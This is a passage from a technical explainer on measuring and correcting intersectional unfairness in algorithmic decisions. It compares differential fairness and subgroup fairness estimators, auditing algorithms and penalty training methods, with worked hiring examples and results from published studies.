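Suppose a system gives everyone an 80% chance of selection, and an auditor divides 5,000 people into 100 cells of 50. Chance alone will typically produce about 46 selections (92%) in the highest cell and about 33 (66%) in the lowest. The lower rate is 0.72 times the higher one, which fails the 80% rule. The rejection rates of 8% and 34% give an ε of about 1.45, although the true ε is 0.

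This happens because the worst ratio compares the two most extreme cells, which are often extreme partly by chance. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested six common summaries of disparity, including the ratio and the difference between the highest and lowest groups. They simulated 5,000 people split into 5 to 150 equal groups, and they knew each group's true performance. All six summaries overstated the true disparity on average, and the error grew as they split the same people into more groups.

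Comparisons between attributes can therefore mislead. If a model's true disparities by language and by age are the same, but the data contain 40 languages and 15 age groups, the disparity by language will tend to look larger. Likewise, when an auditor adds an attribute and ε rises, part of the increase may be noise.

Lum and colleagues propose measuring the variance of the groups' rates instead, because they can correct its bias. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the groups' average sampling variance, so they subtract an estimate of the sampling variance. In the example above, the sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, and subtracting it leaves a variance of about zero.

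Confidence intervals need a further correction. They are often constructed with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed data. Each draw adds a second layer of chance variation, so Lum and colleagues subtract roughly twice as much as for the variance estimate itself. In four simulated scenarios with 100 groups each, their 95% intervals contained the true variance between 93.0% and 99.7% of the time. When the groups were truly equal, intervals without the second correction never contained it. On the Adult data, uncorrected intervals indicated that a model's true positive rate varied by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

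The variance doesn't have the intersectionality property. If a model selects 40% of each of two cells of women and 60% of each of two cells of men, the paper's formula gives a variance of 0.013 across the four cells and 0.020 across the two sexes. An auditor who uses the variance has to calculate it separately for each attribute.

### Raw counts and smoothing

The simplest way to estimate ε is to use the observed rates, as the hiring example does. This keeps the intersectionality property, because the theorem applies to a sample as well as to a whole population. But the estimate can be far from the population's ε, and it is infinite if the employer selects nobody from one cell and somebody from another.

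Smoothing avoids infinite values by adding α artificial people to each outcome in each group. With two outcomes, the estimated selection rate is

(number selected + α) / (number of members + 2α).

With α = 1, Black women's rate becomes 11/52 (21.2%), Black men's becomes 61/102 (59.8%), and ε falls from 1.10 to 1.04. The choice of α has little effect on ε here but a large effect when a count is zero. If the employer had selected no Black women, ε would be 3.44 with α = 1 and 5.71 with α = 0.1.

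Smoothing each group separately can also break the intersectionality property. Suppose the attributes are sex and something with ten values, such as region, and each of the 20 cells contains one person. The employer selects all ten men and none of the ten women. With α = 1, the estimates are:

| Groups compared | Men's rate | Women's rate | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 2/3 | 1/3 | ln 2 = 0.69 |
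| Sex, smoothed separately | 11/12 | 1/12 | ln 11 = 2.40 |
| Sex, adding up the smoothed cells | 20/30 | 10/30 | ln 2 = 0.69 |

The two artificial people outnumber the one real person in each cell, but they barely affect a group of ten. An auditor who smoothed only the cells would wrongly conclude that ε for sex is at most 0.69.

Adding up the smoothed cell counts restores the property, because every figure is then based on the same set of real and artificial people. But it can hide strong evidence. If ten men are selected and ten women are rejected, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, yet the 40 artificial people reduce the estimated ratio from eleven to two. The estimates for the cells and for sex are then consistent, but both may be badly wrong.

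Molina and Loiseau criticise smoothing for similar reasons. If the sample contains nobody from a cell, smoothing gives each outcome the same probability there, so the cell that the system treats worst may have no effect on ε. They also drew samples of 2,000 people from census data with eight protected attributes. The smoothed estimates hardly changed when the true ε did, because they depended mostly on α.

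For cases where almost everyone gets the same decision, Islam and colleagues suggest adding up the model's predicted probabilities of selection instead of counting selections. These totals also protect broader groups automatically if the auditor doesn't smooth each group separately, but they measure scores rather than decisions. If a model with a cut-off of 0.50 scores everyone in one group at 0.51 and everyone in another at 0.49, it selects all of the first group and none of the second, although their average scores differ by only 0.02. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proves that no rescaling can fix this mismatch in general.

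### Leaving out small cells

An auditor might instead leave out cells with too few people to measure. The guarantee can then fail, as the hiring example showed. When Black women are left out, ε is 0.300 across the remaining cells, but ε for sex among all 1,000 applicants is 0.312. The theorem still holds for the 950 applicants who remain, among whom ε for sex is 0.260, but the limit of 0.300 does not cover all 1,000.

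The auditor can still set a valid upper limit on ε for sex by using the number of people left out. Fifty of the 450 women are Black. The selection rate for all women would be 184/450, or 40.9%, if the employer had selected none of these 50, and 52.0% if it had selected all of them. Men's rate is 58.4%, so ε for sex is at most 0.356, however many of the Black women the employer selected.

*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* drops intersections that contain less than a minimum share of the data but keeps single-attribute groups, such as women and men. For each group it keeps, it compares the distribution of the model's scores inside the group with the distribution outside it. It does not weight this comparison by group size.

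The paper proves a limit on the sampling error for all the listed groups at once. Apart from a term for the flexibility of the model, the limit is proportional to

√(ln(2 × sample size × number of groups) / size of the smallest group).

If the rest of the population is smaller than the group, the size of the rest counts instead. With 10,000 people, lengthening the list from 1,024 groups to 59,048 raises this figure by only 11% if the smallest group stays the same size. Reducing the smallest group from 400 people to 100 doubles it. Adding large groups such as women to the list therefore reduces accuracy very little.

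The paper leaves out small cells because equal treatment of a few people in a sample doesn't guarantee equal treatment in the population. But the people in those cells then have no protection of their own. If Black women fell below the minimum share, the employer could reject all of them as long as the figures for women and for Black people stayed within the limit.

### Borrowing information from larger groups

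Foulds and colleagues estimate the rates of small cells using data from larger groups. Their simplest method is logistic regression, which assigns a number to each attribute value and adds them to predict a cell's rate. Data about all women and all Black people then contribute to the estimate for Black women.

The hierarchical version starts from this prediction and lets each cell deviate from it. The data determine how large the deviations tend to be. The estimate for a cell with many people moves close to the cell's observed rate, while the estimate for a cell with few people stays near the prediction. The method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible rates for each cell.

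To test the methods, they estimated ε from 1% of the data and compared the results with a consensus of all their methods on the full data. The average errors in ε were:

| Method | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 2.105 | 0.541 |
| Smoothed counts | 0.740 | 0.485 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.572 | 0.208 |
| Hierarchical version | 0.341 | 0.393 |

An error of 2.105 means the estimated ratio is wrong by a factor of about eight, and an error of 0.341 means it is wrong by a factor of 1.4. The hierarchical version also reduced the average error in γ, from 0.028 to 0.011 on Adult and from 0.028 to 0.015 on COMPAS.

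The researchers separately tested how well each method predicted the cells' rates in new data. The hierarchical version was never the most accurate, but it was the only method that beat both raw and smoothed counts every time. They recommend it for sparse data.

The estimate of ε can depend on the order of the calculation. An auditor can average the plausible rates for each cell and then calculate ε once, or calculate ε for each plausible set of rates and take the median. Foulds and colleagues found that the median was sometimes far from the true value in artificial data. This is probably the effect that Lum and colleagues describe, since every plausible set of rates has its own chance extremes.

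The intersectionality property still holds if the auditor uses one model for all the cells and averages its rates, weighted by cell size, to get the rates for broader groups. In every plausible set of rates, ε for sex is then no higher than ε for the cells, so the upper end of the interval for the cells is also an upper limit for sex. This guarantee does not hold if the auditor fits a separate model to each attribute, just as it does not hold if the auditor smooths each group separately.

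The weakness of the approach is that it starts from a model in which each attribute has a separate effect. In the gerrymandering example, where a classifier accepts only Black men and white women, logistic regression predicts 50% for every cell because neither sex nor race makes a difference alone. The hierarchical version can correct this only if the cells contain enough people. Otherwise, its estimates rely largely on the assumption of separate effects, which an intersectional audit is supposed to check.

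### Inferring the cells from single attributes

Molina and Loiseau estimate ε for the cells without measuring the cells at all. Under their two independence conditions, it is at most the sum of the ε values for the single attributes. The proof starts from Bayes' rule:

Pr(outcome | cell) = Pr(outcome) × Pr(cell | outcome) / Pr(cell).

If the attributes are independent in the population and among people with each outcome, both probabilities of belonging to the cell are products with one factor per attribute. The ratio between two cells is then the product of one ratio per attribute, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms.

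Real attributes are rarely independent, so their main theorem adds a penalty and promises less. Suppose someone picks an outcome at random, weighted by how common it is, and then two random people who received it. The theorem compares the probabilities of that outcome in the two people's cells. With probability at least 1 − δ, the logarithm of the ratio is at most

(sum for the single attributes) + 2√2 × s\* / √δ.

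The number s\* measures how far the attributes are from meeting both conditions, and it is zero if they do. An auditor can estimate it fairly accurately because the error depends on the size of the whole sample, not on the number of people in each cell. But even a small s\* raises the limit substantially. With δ = 0.1, an s\* of 0.1 adds 0.89 to the limit, which allows the ratio to be 2.4 times as large.

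Molina and Loiseau tested the approach on a model that predicts poverty, using about 2.5 million records from the 1990 US census and 12 sets of eight protected attributes. The sum alone was fairly close to the true ε on average, but the theorem's limit was much higher. They acknowledge that their limits "are not very effective" and value them mainly for what they show about single attributes and intersections.

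The sum can also be far too low. In artificial data with ten attributes, each cell had a random rate. The rate for each single-attribute group was an average over hundreds of cells, so these groups had almost equal rates and the sum was close to zero, however much the cells differed.

The algorithm therefore combines attributes when there is enough data. It starts with single attributes and repeatedly merges the two sets that give the lowest s\*. It stops when any further merger would create a group in which nobody received one of the outcomes. With enough data, it eventually merges all the attributes, so the estimate approaches the true ε.

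The version with δ doesn't have the intersectionality property. Suppose the employer in the hiring example selects no Black women and half of every other cell. Only about 9% of the random comparisons are between a Black woman and someone from another cell, so with δ = 0.1 the cells pass at ε = 0. But the employer selects 50% of men and 44% of women, and about half of the comparisons are between a man and a woman, so ε for sex has to be at least 0.12.

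### What a standard should require for small groups

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that no measure based only on observed rates makes sense for very small groups. For example, if a group has one member, a model's accuracy for it is either 0% or 100%. They estimate that a European audit could easily involve 2,592 intersectional groups, formed by combining three attributes with two values each, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities.

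They propose three requirements for a fairness measure:

- **Minimal justice:** The standard should not be lower for some groups than for others. The size weight violates this requirement because it allows larger gaps in smaller groups.
- **Consistent conceptualization:** The measure should apply one idea of fairness without exceptions. They object that the δ in the work by Molina and Loiseau allows severe discrimination against a small number of people.
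- **Incentive compatibility:** The measure should not reward an organisation for collecting less data or for making predictions it knows are wrong.

They argue that weighting by group size also discourages data collection. Suppose a model's accuracy for a group is 70 percentage points below its overall accuracy. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the size-weighted gap is 0.007. If the organisation collects more data on the group, raising its share to 20%, the size-weighted gap rises to 0.14 (the paper misprints this as 0.014), even if the accuracy gap stays the same. An auditor can avoid this by using each group's share of the population instead of its share of the data.

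As an alternative, Himmelreich and colleagues ask whether a model performs well enough for every group, not whether it performs equally well. For a group of n people with an observed rate m, they calculate

m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m) / n).

Their optimistic measure treats the model as fair unless the data show otherwise, so it reports the lowest upper end of any group's range. The pessimistic measure requires evidence of fairness, so it reports the lowest of the lower ends. For selection rates in the hiring example, the two measures are 29% and 11%, both from the range for Black women.

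If there were only five Black women and the employer had selected one, the optimistic figure would rise to 49% and the pessimistic one would drop to zero. An organisation judged by the optimistic measure could therefore benefit from having less data, as Himmelreich and colleagues recognise. In their experiments on public datasets, both figures tended to rise as they added data about the worst-off group. But they also retrained the models on this data, so the increase may partly reflect better models.

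The pessimistic approach protects coarser groups. If an auditor has shown that every cell's true rate is at least c, then every coarser group's rate is also at least c, because it is a weighted average of the rates in its cells. The optimistic approach doesn't protect coarser groups, because many small shortfalls that the auditor can't detect in individual cells can become detectable when the cells are combined.

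Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 2,592 groups, separate tests at the 5% level would flag about 130 by chance even if the model were fair to all of them. The simple versions of these measures don't account for this.

### Counting only gaps that exceed chance

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the difference between a group's selection rate and everyone else's could be due to chance. It uses a standard test based on the normal distribution if both the group and everyone else include at least 30 selected and 30 rejected people. Otherwise, it uses a Bayesian test that adds one artificial person to each of these four counts.

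They also work out when a group is too small for any test to detect that a system disadvantages it. If the system rejects 30% of the population, a disadvantage to a group of ten is significant only if at least six members are rejected. If it rejects 50%, nine must be rejected. If it rejects 90%, the group needs at least 35 members for the disadvantage to be significant, even if all of them are rejected. A system that selects only a few people can therefore reject everyone in a small group without failing the test.

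Ferrara and colleagues compared their tests with a fixed limit of ten percentage points on 20 random splits of the COMPAS and Adult data. For some small groups, the fixed limit found a violation in about half of the splits, while their test consistently found too little evidence. In some large groups, their test detected gaps that the fixed limit missed. They also plotted the size-weighted gap of every group and found that no single value of γ separated the groups with significant gaps from the rest.

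*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* turns these yes-or-no results into a measure called the significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearest end of the gap's confidence interval. If the interval contains zero, the excess is zero. In the hiring example, using the normal distribution for every group, the figures in percentage points are:

| Group | Gap from everyone else | 95% interval | Significant excess |
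|---|---|---|---|
| White men | +11.8 | 5.6 to 18.0 | 5.6 |
| White women | −9.2 | −15.5 to −2.9 | 2.9 |
| Black men | +9.4 | −0.7 to 19.6 | 0 |
| Black women | −33.2 | −44.7 to −21.6 | 21.6 |
| Women | −15.3 | −21.4 to −9.1 | 9.1 |

The employer selected only ten Black women, so the method would use the Bayesian test for them. That test gives an excess of about 20 points. Black women have the largest excess even though they are the smallest cell. Black men have a higher selection rate than white men, but there are too few of them to rule out chance.

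The significant excess doesn't have the intersectionality property either. Suppose 20 women and 20 men apply from each of ten regions, and the employer selects 8 of the women and 12 of the men from each region. The selection rate in each cell of 20 people is about 10.5 points from everyone else's, but the margin of error is about 22 points, so every cell has an excess of zero. Women as a whole have a rate of 40% and men 60%. The margin of error for that gap is only 9.6 points, which leaves an excess of 10.4 points. An auditor who uses this measure must therefore test the coarser groups as well as the cells.

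Training a model to reduce gaps that may be due to chance can make its predictions worse. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* gives an example with German credit data, where the 32 groups had about 16 people each in the training data and almost none of the gaps were statistically significant. With a strong penalty on all gaps, the model's log loss, a measure of prediction error, rose from about 0.53 to 0.69, which is as bad as giving everyone a 50% chance. When the same penalty applied mainly to the significant gaps, the log loss stayed at about 0.53.

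But an excess of zero doesn't show that a group is treated fairly. According to the paper, real unfairness to a small group can go undetected, and the paper's training method then does little to reduce it. A narrow confidence interval around zero is evidence that any gap is small, while a wide one means the auditor needs more data.

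## Finding and correcting violations by machine learning

An auditor can check differential fairness by counting each cell's rates in one pass through the data, because ε depends only on the highest and lowest rates. Subgroup fairness takes more work because the auditor must also check the coarser groups separately, and the amount of extra work depends on the list of groups.

### Adding up the cells

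If the list contains the cells and the coarser groups, the auditor can build every group's figures from the cells. Filippi and colleagues give a procedure for attributes with two values each. They write a group as a row of symbols, with 0 or 1 for an attribute that the group fixes and a star for one it leaves open. If the first symbol stands for sex and the second for race, Black women could be (1, 1), women (1, \*) and all applicants (\*, \*). The procedure has three steps:

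1. Go through the data once and count the members and selections in each cell.
2. Take a group with a star and replace its first star with 0 and then with 1. This gives two smaller groups.
3. Add the two groups' counts and store the result. If a smaller group has no counts yet, apply step 2 to it first.

In the hiring example, (1, \*) splits into Black women, of whom 10 of 50 applicants were selected, and white women, of whom 184 of 400 were selected. Adding these counts gives 194 selected out of 450 women.

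Going through all the data again for each group takes about N × 3^M steps for N people and M attributes, while the procedure takes about N + 3^M. Both figures leave out a factor of M for reading each person's attributes. For the 48,842 people in the Adult data and ten attributes, repeated passes take about 2.9 billion steps and the procedure takes about 108,000.

The list of groups can become too long for this procedure, since 20 attributes give about 3.5 billion. The procedure also has to start from cells, which don't exist in any useful sense when a protected attribute is a number, such as a percentage or an income.

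### Auditing as a prediction problem

Kearns and colleagues found a way to look for an unfairly treated group without checking every group individually. The auditor tries to predict the system's decisions from the protected attributes alone.

Suppose a system selects exactly half of all applicants. The auditor picks a group g, guesses "selected" for its members and guesses "rejected" for everyone else. Let d(g) be the group's size-weighted gap with its sign, as before. The correct guesses are of two kinds:

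- Selected members of g make up ½ × Pr(g) + d(g) of the population.
- The people outside g have the opposite gap, so rejected outsiders make up ½ × (1 − Pr(g)) + d(g).

Together, the share of correct guesses is

½ + 2 × d(g).

The group that best predicts the decisions is therefore the group with the largest gap. If a group is selected too rarely, the auditor guesses "rejected" for its members and "accepted" for everyone else. In the gerrymandering example, guessing "accepted" for Black men and white women and "rejected" for everyone else is always right, which gives the maximum gap of 0.25. If no listed group lets the auditor guess more than 56% of decisions correctly, the system is fair at γ = 0.03. Kearns and colleagues prove this equivalence for methods that find only an approximately best group.

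If the overall selection rate, b, isn't 50%, the auditor has to weight the guesses. Each selected member of a group adds 1 − b points to the group's score, and each rejected member subtracts b points. The score divided by the number of applicants is the group's signed gap. In the hiring example, a selection adds 0.485 points and a rejection subtracts 0.515. Women score 194 × 0.485 − 256 × 0.515 = −37.75, the same shortfall as before. Finding the group with the highest or lowest score is a standard learning problem in which some mistakes count more than others.

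The auditor needs only the protected attributes and the decisions for this. A credit-scoring company could keep the rest of its data secret, and the auditor wouldn't even need to know that the data exist. (For the false-positive form, the auditor also needs the correct decisions.)

### Why the search can be hard

Computer scientists already knew that the matching prediction problem is hard in the worst case, even for simple groups, so Kearns and colleagues conclude from the equivalence that auditing is hard too. Under standard assumptions about computation, no method can always find an unfair combination of attribute values in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The same is true of groups defined by a cut-off on a weighted score, known as linear thresholds.

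Arbitrary unions of cells are far more numerous but much easier to search, because the auditor can decide on each cell separately and keep those with positive gaps. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* proves that a group's size-weighted gap is proportional to the difference between its share of selected people and its share of rejected people, which gives another way to find these cells. White women in the hiring example are 35.7% of those selected and 44.5% of those rejected, so their cell doesn't belong in the worst union.

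An auditor who can use only combinations of attribute values can't group cells this freely. If Black men and white women are the two cells with too many selections, the only group the auditor can use that contains both is the whole population.

If the auditor can combine cells freely and the attributes are so detailed that every person has their own cell, the worst union is everyone the system selected. For a system that selects half of the applicants, that union's size-weighted gap is 0.25 no matter how the system chooses them. Limiting the auditor to groups with a short description avoids this uninformative result but makes the worst group hard to find.

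Later work has looked for easier cases. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) splits the search for the worst linear threshold into a series of simpler learning problems, so solving those completes the audit. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends earlier hardness results to thresholds that pass through the origin, even when the attributes follow a normal distribution. Such a threshold divides the population in half, so the difficulty doesn't come from tiny groups. Both papers concern continuous attributes, which leaves out categories such as sex and race.

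A particular audit can succeed even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Methods such as logistic regression often learn well on real data. The equivalence between auditing and prediction holds for each dataset separately, so a method that can solve the prediction problem on the auditor's data can also find the unfair group there. If the list of groups is short enough, the auditor can check every group directly.

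### Groups without cells

The prediction approach is most useful for data such as Communities and Crime, which describes 1,994 US communities. Kearns and colleagues chose 18 protected attributes, including the percentages of different racial groups among residents and police officers, and the average income of each racial group. All 18 are numeric, so almost every community would be its own cell. Splitting each attribute into "high" and "low" would still produce 262,144 cells, over 100 times the number of communities, so an ε for these cells would be meaningless.

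A linear threshold avoids the problem by defining each group with a weighted sum of attributes and a cut-off. For example, one group might be communities with many Black residents and few Black police officers. A community with very many Black residents could then belong to the group even if it had a moderate number of Black officers.

Kearns and colleagues search for the worst threshold with linear regression. They audit false positives, which here are communities that a model wrongly labels as high in violent crime. For communities that aren't high in violent crime, the regression uses the 18 attributes to predict how likely the model is to mislabel each one. Communities with above-average predictions form one candidate group, and the rest form another. This is fast, but it doesn't always find the worst group.

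### A game between two programs

Knowing the worst group isn't enough to repair a model, because a correction for one group can create a gap for another. Kearns and colleagues therefore set up training as a game between a learning program and an auditing program:

1. The learning program chooses a classifier with few errors.
2. The auditing program looks for the group with the largest size-weighted gap. If the gap exceeds γ, it adds a penalty for that group.
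3. The learning program chooses a new classifier that minimises errors plus the average of all penalties so far.
4. The auditing program looks for the worst group under an equal mixture of all the classifiers so far, and the two programs repeat steps 3 and 4.

The final system is the mixture, which picks one of its classifiers at random for each decision, so two communities with identical data can get different answers.

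The game is zero-sum, so one program's gain is the other's loss. At its equilibrium, the mixture has nearly the lowest error possible within the limit γ. Kearns and colleagues prove that one version of the game gets close to this equilibrium in a limited number of rounds if each program solves its learning problem perfectly. Still, their formula gives about 6.6 million rounds for 1,994 communities, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence. In their experiments, they used a simpler version whose guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many rounds.

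On Communities and Crime, most runs settled down within about 8,000 rounds. The task was to identify the 30% of communities with the most violent crime, so a model that never predicts high crime is wrong 30% of the time. The game produced a range of models:

| | Error | Largest gap found |
|---|---|---|
| Fairest model | about 21% | 0 |
| Most accurate model | about 12% | 0.025 |

A gap of 0.025 means that some group has about 50 more or fewer wrongly labelled communities than its proportional share. Removing every gap that the auditing program could find nearly doubled the error, but many models had intermediate gaps and error rates. Kearns and colleagues measured these figures on their training data, so they don't show how the models would perform on new communities.

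Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, tested the game on four datasets, again measuring results on the training data. In all four, they found models that reduced the subgroup gaps without a severe loss of accuracy. They also trained models to equalise false positive rates on each protected attribute separately, then audited them on subgroups defined by linear thresholds. Many of these models still treated some subgroups unfairly.

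The game also covers coarser groups. Suppose the score counts 1 for being a woman and 1 for being Black. A cut-off of 2 picks out Black women, and giving race a weight of zero and lowering the cut-off to 1 picks out all women. Linear thresholds therefore include every cell and every coarser group, so one search covers them all, as long as it finds the worst group.

### Exact search

Linear regression can miss the worst group completely. In the gerrymandering example, it predicts a 50% acceptance rate for everyone, as logistic regression does, so the auditing program would report no unfairness. But a linear threshold can pick out each of the four cells, and each has a gap of 0.125. If the program finds a group, that proves a violation, but finding none does not rule one out.

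Mixed-integer optimisation can provide that proof. It solves problems in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Here, an unknown is 1 if an attribute value is part of the group's description and 0 if it isn't. The solver rules out whole families of descriptions that can't beat the best one so far. When none are left, it has proved which group is the worst. This can still take exponentially long, but solvers have become much faster.

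*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* tested the method on five sets of Californian census data, using samples of 50,000 people. For groups defined by combinations of attribute values, the solver found the worst group and proved that it was the worst. For groups defined by linear thresholds, it ran out of time before finishing a proof, but it consistently found larger gaps than GerryFair, the software that Kearns and colleagues released. It could do so even in a five-minute run. According to the paper, GerryFair might therefore label a system fair at a given γ when it isn't.

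The largest of these datasets by number of groups had 12 protected attributes and about 56 million combinations of their values. Adding up cells would still be practical for a single audit of that size. Training is a different matter, because no solver can handle 56 million fairness constraints at once. The paper's solution is to add a constraint only when a model violates it:

1. The solver looks for an accurate model without any fairness constraints.
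2. A second search looks for a group whose gap exceeds γ.
3. If there is one, the solver adds a constraint for that group and continues from step 1.

The solver needed about ten constraints on average for the dataset with 56 million groups when it searched combinations of attribute values. No run on any dataset needed more than 47. The models lost little accuracy and kept to the limit almost exactly on the training data. On new data the gaps were slightly over the limit, mostly by less than half of it. GerryFair kept to the limit less reliably, and its models were usually no more accurate.

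These experiments used linear models, training data on 10,000 people and a four-hour time limit. The method suits small models that people can read but is not practical for large neural networks.

The paper leaves out differential fairness because ratios don't fit the linear constraints that the solver needs. This is a real obstacle to searching for the worst group, since the group's size is then unknown. In training, however, the engineer knows the cells in advance and can set ε to a fixed number. With two extra unknowns, L and H, the following constraints are enough:

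- Every cell's selection rate lies between L and H.
- H ≤ e^ε × L.
- 1 − L ≤ e^ε × (1 − H).

These constraints are all linear, because a cell's selection rate is the sum of its decisions divided by a known number of people. With 32 cells there are only 66 constraints, and the limit also holds for every coarser group because of the intersectionality property.

### Training with a penalty

Islam and colleagues correct neural networks with a simpler method. During training, the network minimises

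prediction error + λ × max(0, ε − target).

The number λ (lambda) sets how much fairness counts compared with accuracy. The penalty stops once ε reaches the target, which can be 0, 0.223 (from the 80% rule) or the ε of the original data. The calculation uses only the cells.

Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, but a decision flips suddenly when a score crosses the cut-off. Islam and colleagues therefore calculate ε from the sums of the predicted probabilities. With large datasets, networks usually learn from small batches, and a batch may contain nobody from some cells, so the method keeps a running estimate of each cell's counts and updates it a little with every batch.

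In 2023 they compared this penalty with one that replaces ε by γ. For each penalty, they chose the λ that gave the fairest model by its own measure while reducing accuracy by at most 5%. With a target of 0, the results on test data were:

| Dataset | Penalty | Accuracy | ε | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | 83.1% | 1.591 | 0.042 |
| Adult | Differential fairness | 79.5% | 0.305 | 0.007 |
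| Adult | Subgroup fairness | 79.8% | 0.733 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | None | 67.1% | 0.743 | 0.034 |
| COMPAS | Differential fairness | 67.2% | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| COMPAS | Subgroup fairness | 66.0% | 0.249 | 0.003 |
| HHP | None | 84.3% | 1.791 | 0.022 |
| HHP | Differential fairness | 80.1% | 0.210 | 0.004 |
| HHP | Subgroup fairness | 81.3% | 1.164 | 0.007 |
| HMDA | None | 86.3% | 0.673 | 0.011 |
| HMDA | Differential fairness | 81.9% | 0.240 | 0.004 |
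| HMDA | Subgroup fairness | 85.1% | 0.436 | 0.002 |

On Adult, the differential fairness penalty reduced the largest ratio between cells from 4.9 to 1.4. With the subgroup penalty, the ratio was still 2.1 at almost the same accuracy, even though γ fell to 0.001. On COMPAS, the two penalties gave similar results. On HMDA, the differential fairness penalty lowered accuracy by 4.4 points and the subgroup penalty by only 1.2, so part of the difference in ε may come from the larger loss of accuracy.

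Islam and colleagues used the same penalty method for both definitions because it was simpler and faster with neural networks. Their subgroup models therefore do not test the game that Kearns and colleagues designed. The comparison shows the effect of swapping one measure for the other, not which research group has the better training method.

The differential fairness penalty improved both measures for groups of all sizes, while the subgroup penalty made both worse for very small groups, as we would expect from its size weight. But a penalty on ε can also push a model to correct chance differences in very small groups, which training methods that focus on statistically significant gaps are designed to avoid.

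Protecting one cell was not enough either. When the researchers applied a penalty only to the cell they considered most marginalised, such as Black women from outside the US in the Adult data, ε fell only slightly, from 1.591 to 1.362.

Two details make the results less impressive than they look. Islam and colleagues also calculated ε on the test data from predicted probabilities, so the ratios between actual decisions could be larger. Accuracy also doesn't fully reflect how much the penalties worsened predictions. On Adult, the F1 score fell from 0.60 to 0.38 with the differential fairness penalty and to 0.42 with the subgroup penalty, so both models became much worse at identifying people with high incomes.

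### Treating everyone worse

A model can improve the ratio without helping anyone, which is known as levelling down. In the hiring example, the employer could lower every cell's selection rate to 20%, the rate for Black women. Then ε would be 0, but the employer would interview 200 people instead of 515, and no more Black women than before.

Maheshwari and colleagues consider it a serious weakness of differential fairness that a model can count as fairer while performing worse for both the worst-off and the best-off cell. They compare a model whose performance ranges from 65% to 95% across cells with one that ranges from 50% to 60%. The first has an ε of 0.38 and the second 0.18, so the second counts as fairer. They add that overall accuracy may not reveal the harm, because when there are many cells, most people belong to neither the best-off nor the worst-off one.

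To see whether this happens in practice, they tested four existing methods for making models fairer. One experiment used CelebA, the dataset of face photographs, and a model that predicts whether a person is smiling. Four attributes defined the cells, and the researchers calculated ε from the share of non-smiling people whom the model classified correctly. These are the results for the untreated model and two of the methods:

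| Method | Lowest false positive rate | Highest false positive rate | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 8% | 36% | 0.36 |
| FairGrad | 14% | 39% | 0.34 |
| Adversarial training | 7% | 32% | 0.31 |

FairGrad, which weights groups differently during training, has a slightly better ε than the untreated model, although both of its error rates are higher. Only the increase for the best-off cell is clear. The other two changes are small compared with the variation between the five runs, which weakens the example. Adversarial training, which discourages a model from using information that reveals protected attributes, improved all three figures.

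In another experiment, on predicting anxiety from written answers, three of the four methods made results worse for both the best-off and worst-off cells. But ε rose for all three, so it did reflect the problem there. Maheshwari and colleagues also found that the methods helped the worst-off cell less as they added attributes. On CelebA, the best method's advantage over the untreated model shrank from 26 percentage points with one attribute to three with four. The worst-off cell's results also worsened with more attributes, both under every method and in the untreated model. The researchers' explanation is that each cell had fewer training examples.

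The experiments didn't test Islam and colleagues' penalty, so they don't show whether it levels down. The fall in F1 on the Adult data is a reason to check.

Levelling down can also satisfy measures that don't use ratios. A system that rejects everyone has a γ of 0, and Kearns and colleagues note that such a system always satisfies their definition. The danger is greatest when the number of favourable outcomes isn't fixed, as with loan approvals, or when the measure compares error rates. If the employer has to fill 515 interview slots, equal selection rates would mean selecting 51.5% of every cell, which would raise the rate for Black women.

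Maheshwari and colleagues respond with a measure that also counts the performance of the worst-off cell. An engineer can instead require that no cell's selection rate fall below its level in the uncorrected model. This protects coarser groups too, because their rates are averages of the cells' rates, weighted by the number of applicants in each cell, and retraining doesn't change those numbers.

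## Carrying out and reporting an audit

An audit depends on choices about which decisions to measure, which groups to compare and how large a gap to allow. An auditor who makes these choices after seeing the results can often find a combination that makes the system look fair. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) mentions a risk of "discrimination-hacking", where auditors pick the data or models that give the most favourable figures. In the steps below, the auditor therefore makes these choices before calculating any results.

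### Choose the harm and the rate

The auditor can compare selection rates if any rejection deprives people of something, such as a chance at an interview. If the harm is a wrong decision, such as refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it, the true positive rate fits better.

Selection rates are simpler to audit because the auditor needs only the decisions. Error rates also require the correct answers, which can be biased. Islam and colleagues point out that the COMPAS system defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This treats arrests as crimes, so a model with equal error rates could still reflect unequal policing.

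The auditor should measure the final decisions people receive. A limit on ε for a model's output doesn't cover the decisions of a judge or manager who sees the output and then decides differently. Islam and colleagues suggest treating the model and the human decision-maker as one system and measuring its final decisions. Also measuring the model separately shows whether a gap arises in the model's output or in the human's decisions.

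Some rates are based on too few cases to compare. Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave six language models multiple-choice questions about people described by race and gender, or by race and socioeconomic status. When a question contained too little information, the models usually gave the correct answer, "unknown", which left few other answers for the fairness measures to compare.

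### Fix the attributes and cells before seeing results

The auditor should write down the attributes, their values, the period the data cover and the minimum cell size for reporting a separate figure, because any of these can change the result. For example, adding an attribute can raise ε or lower γ, and merging two ethnic groups can hide a gap between them.

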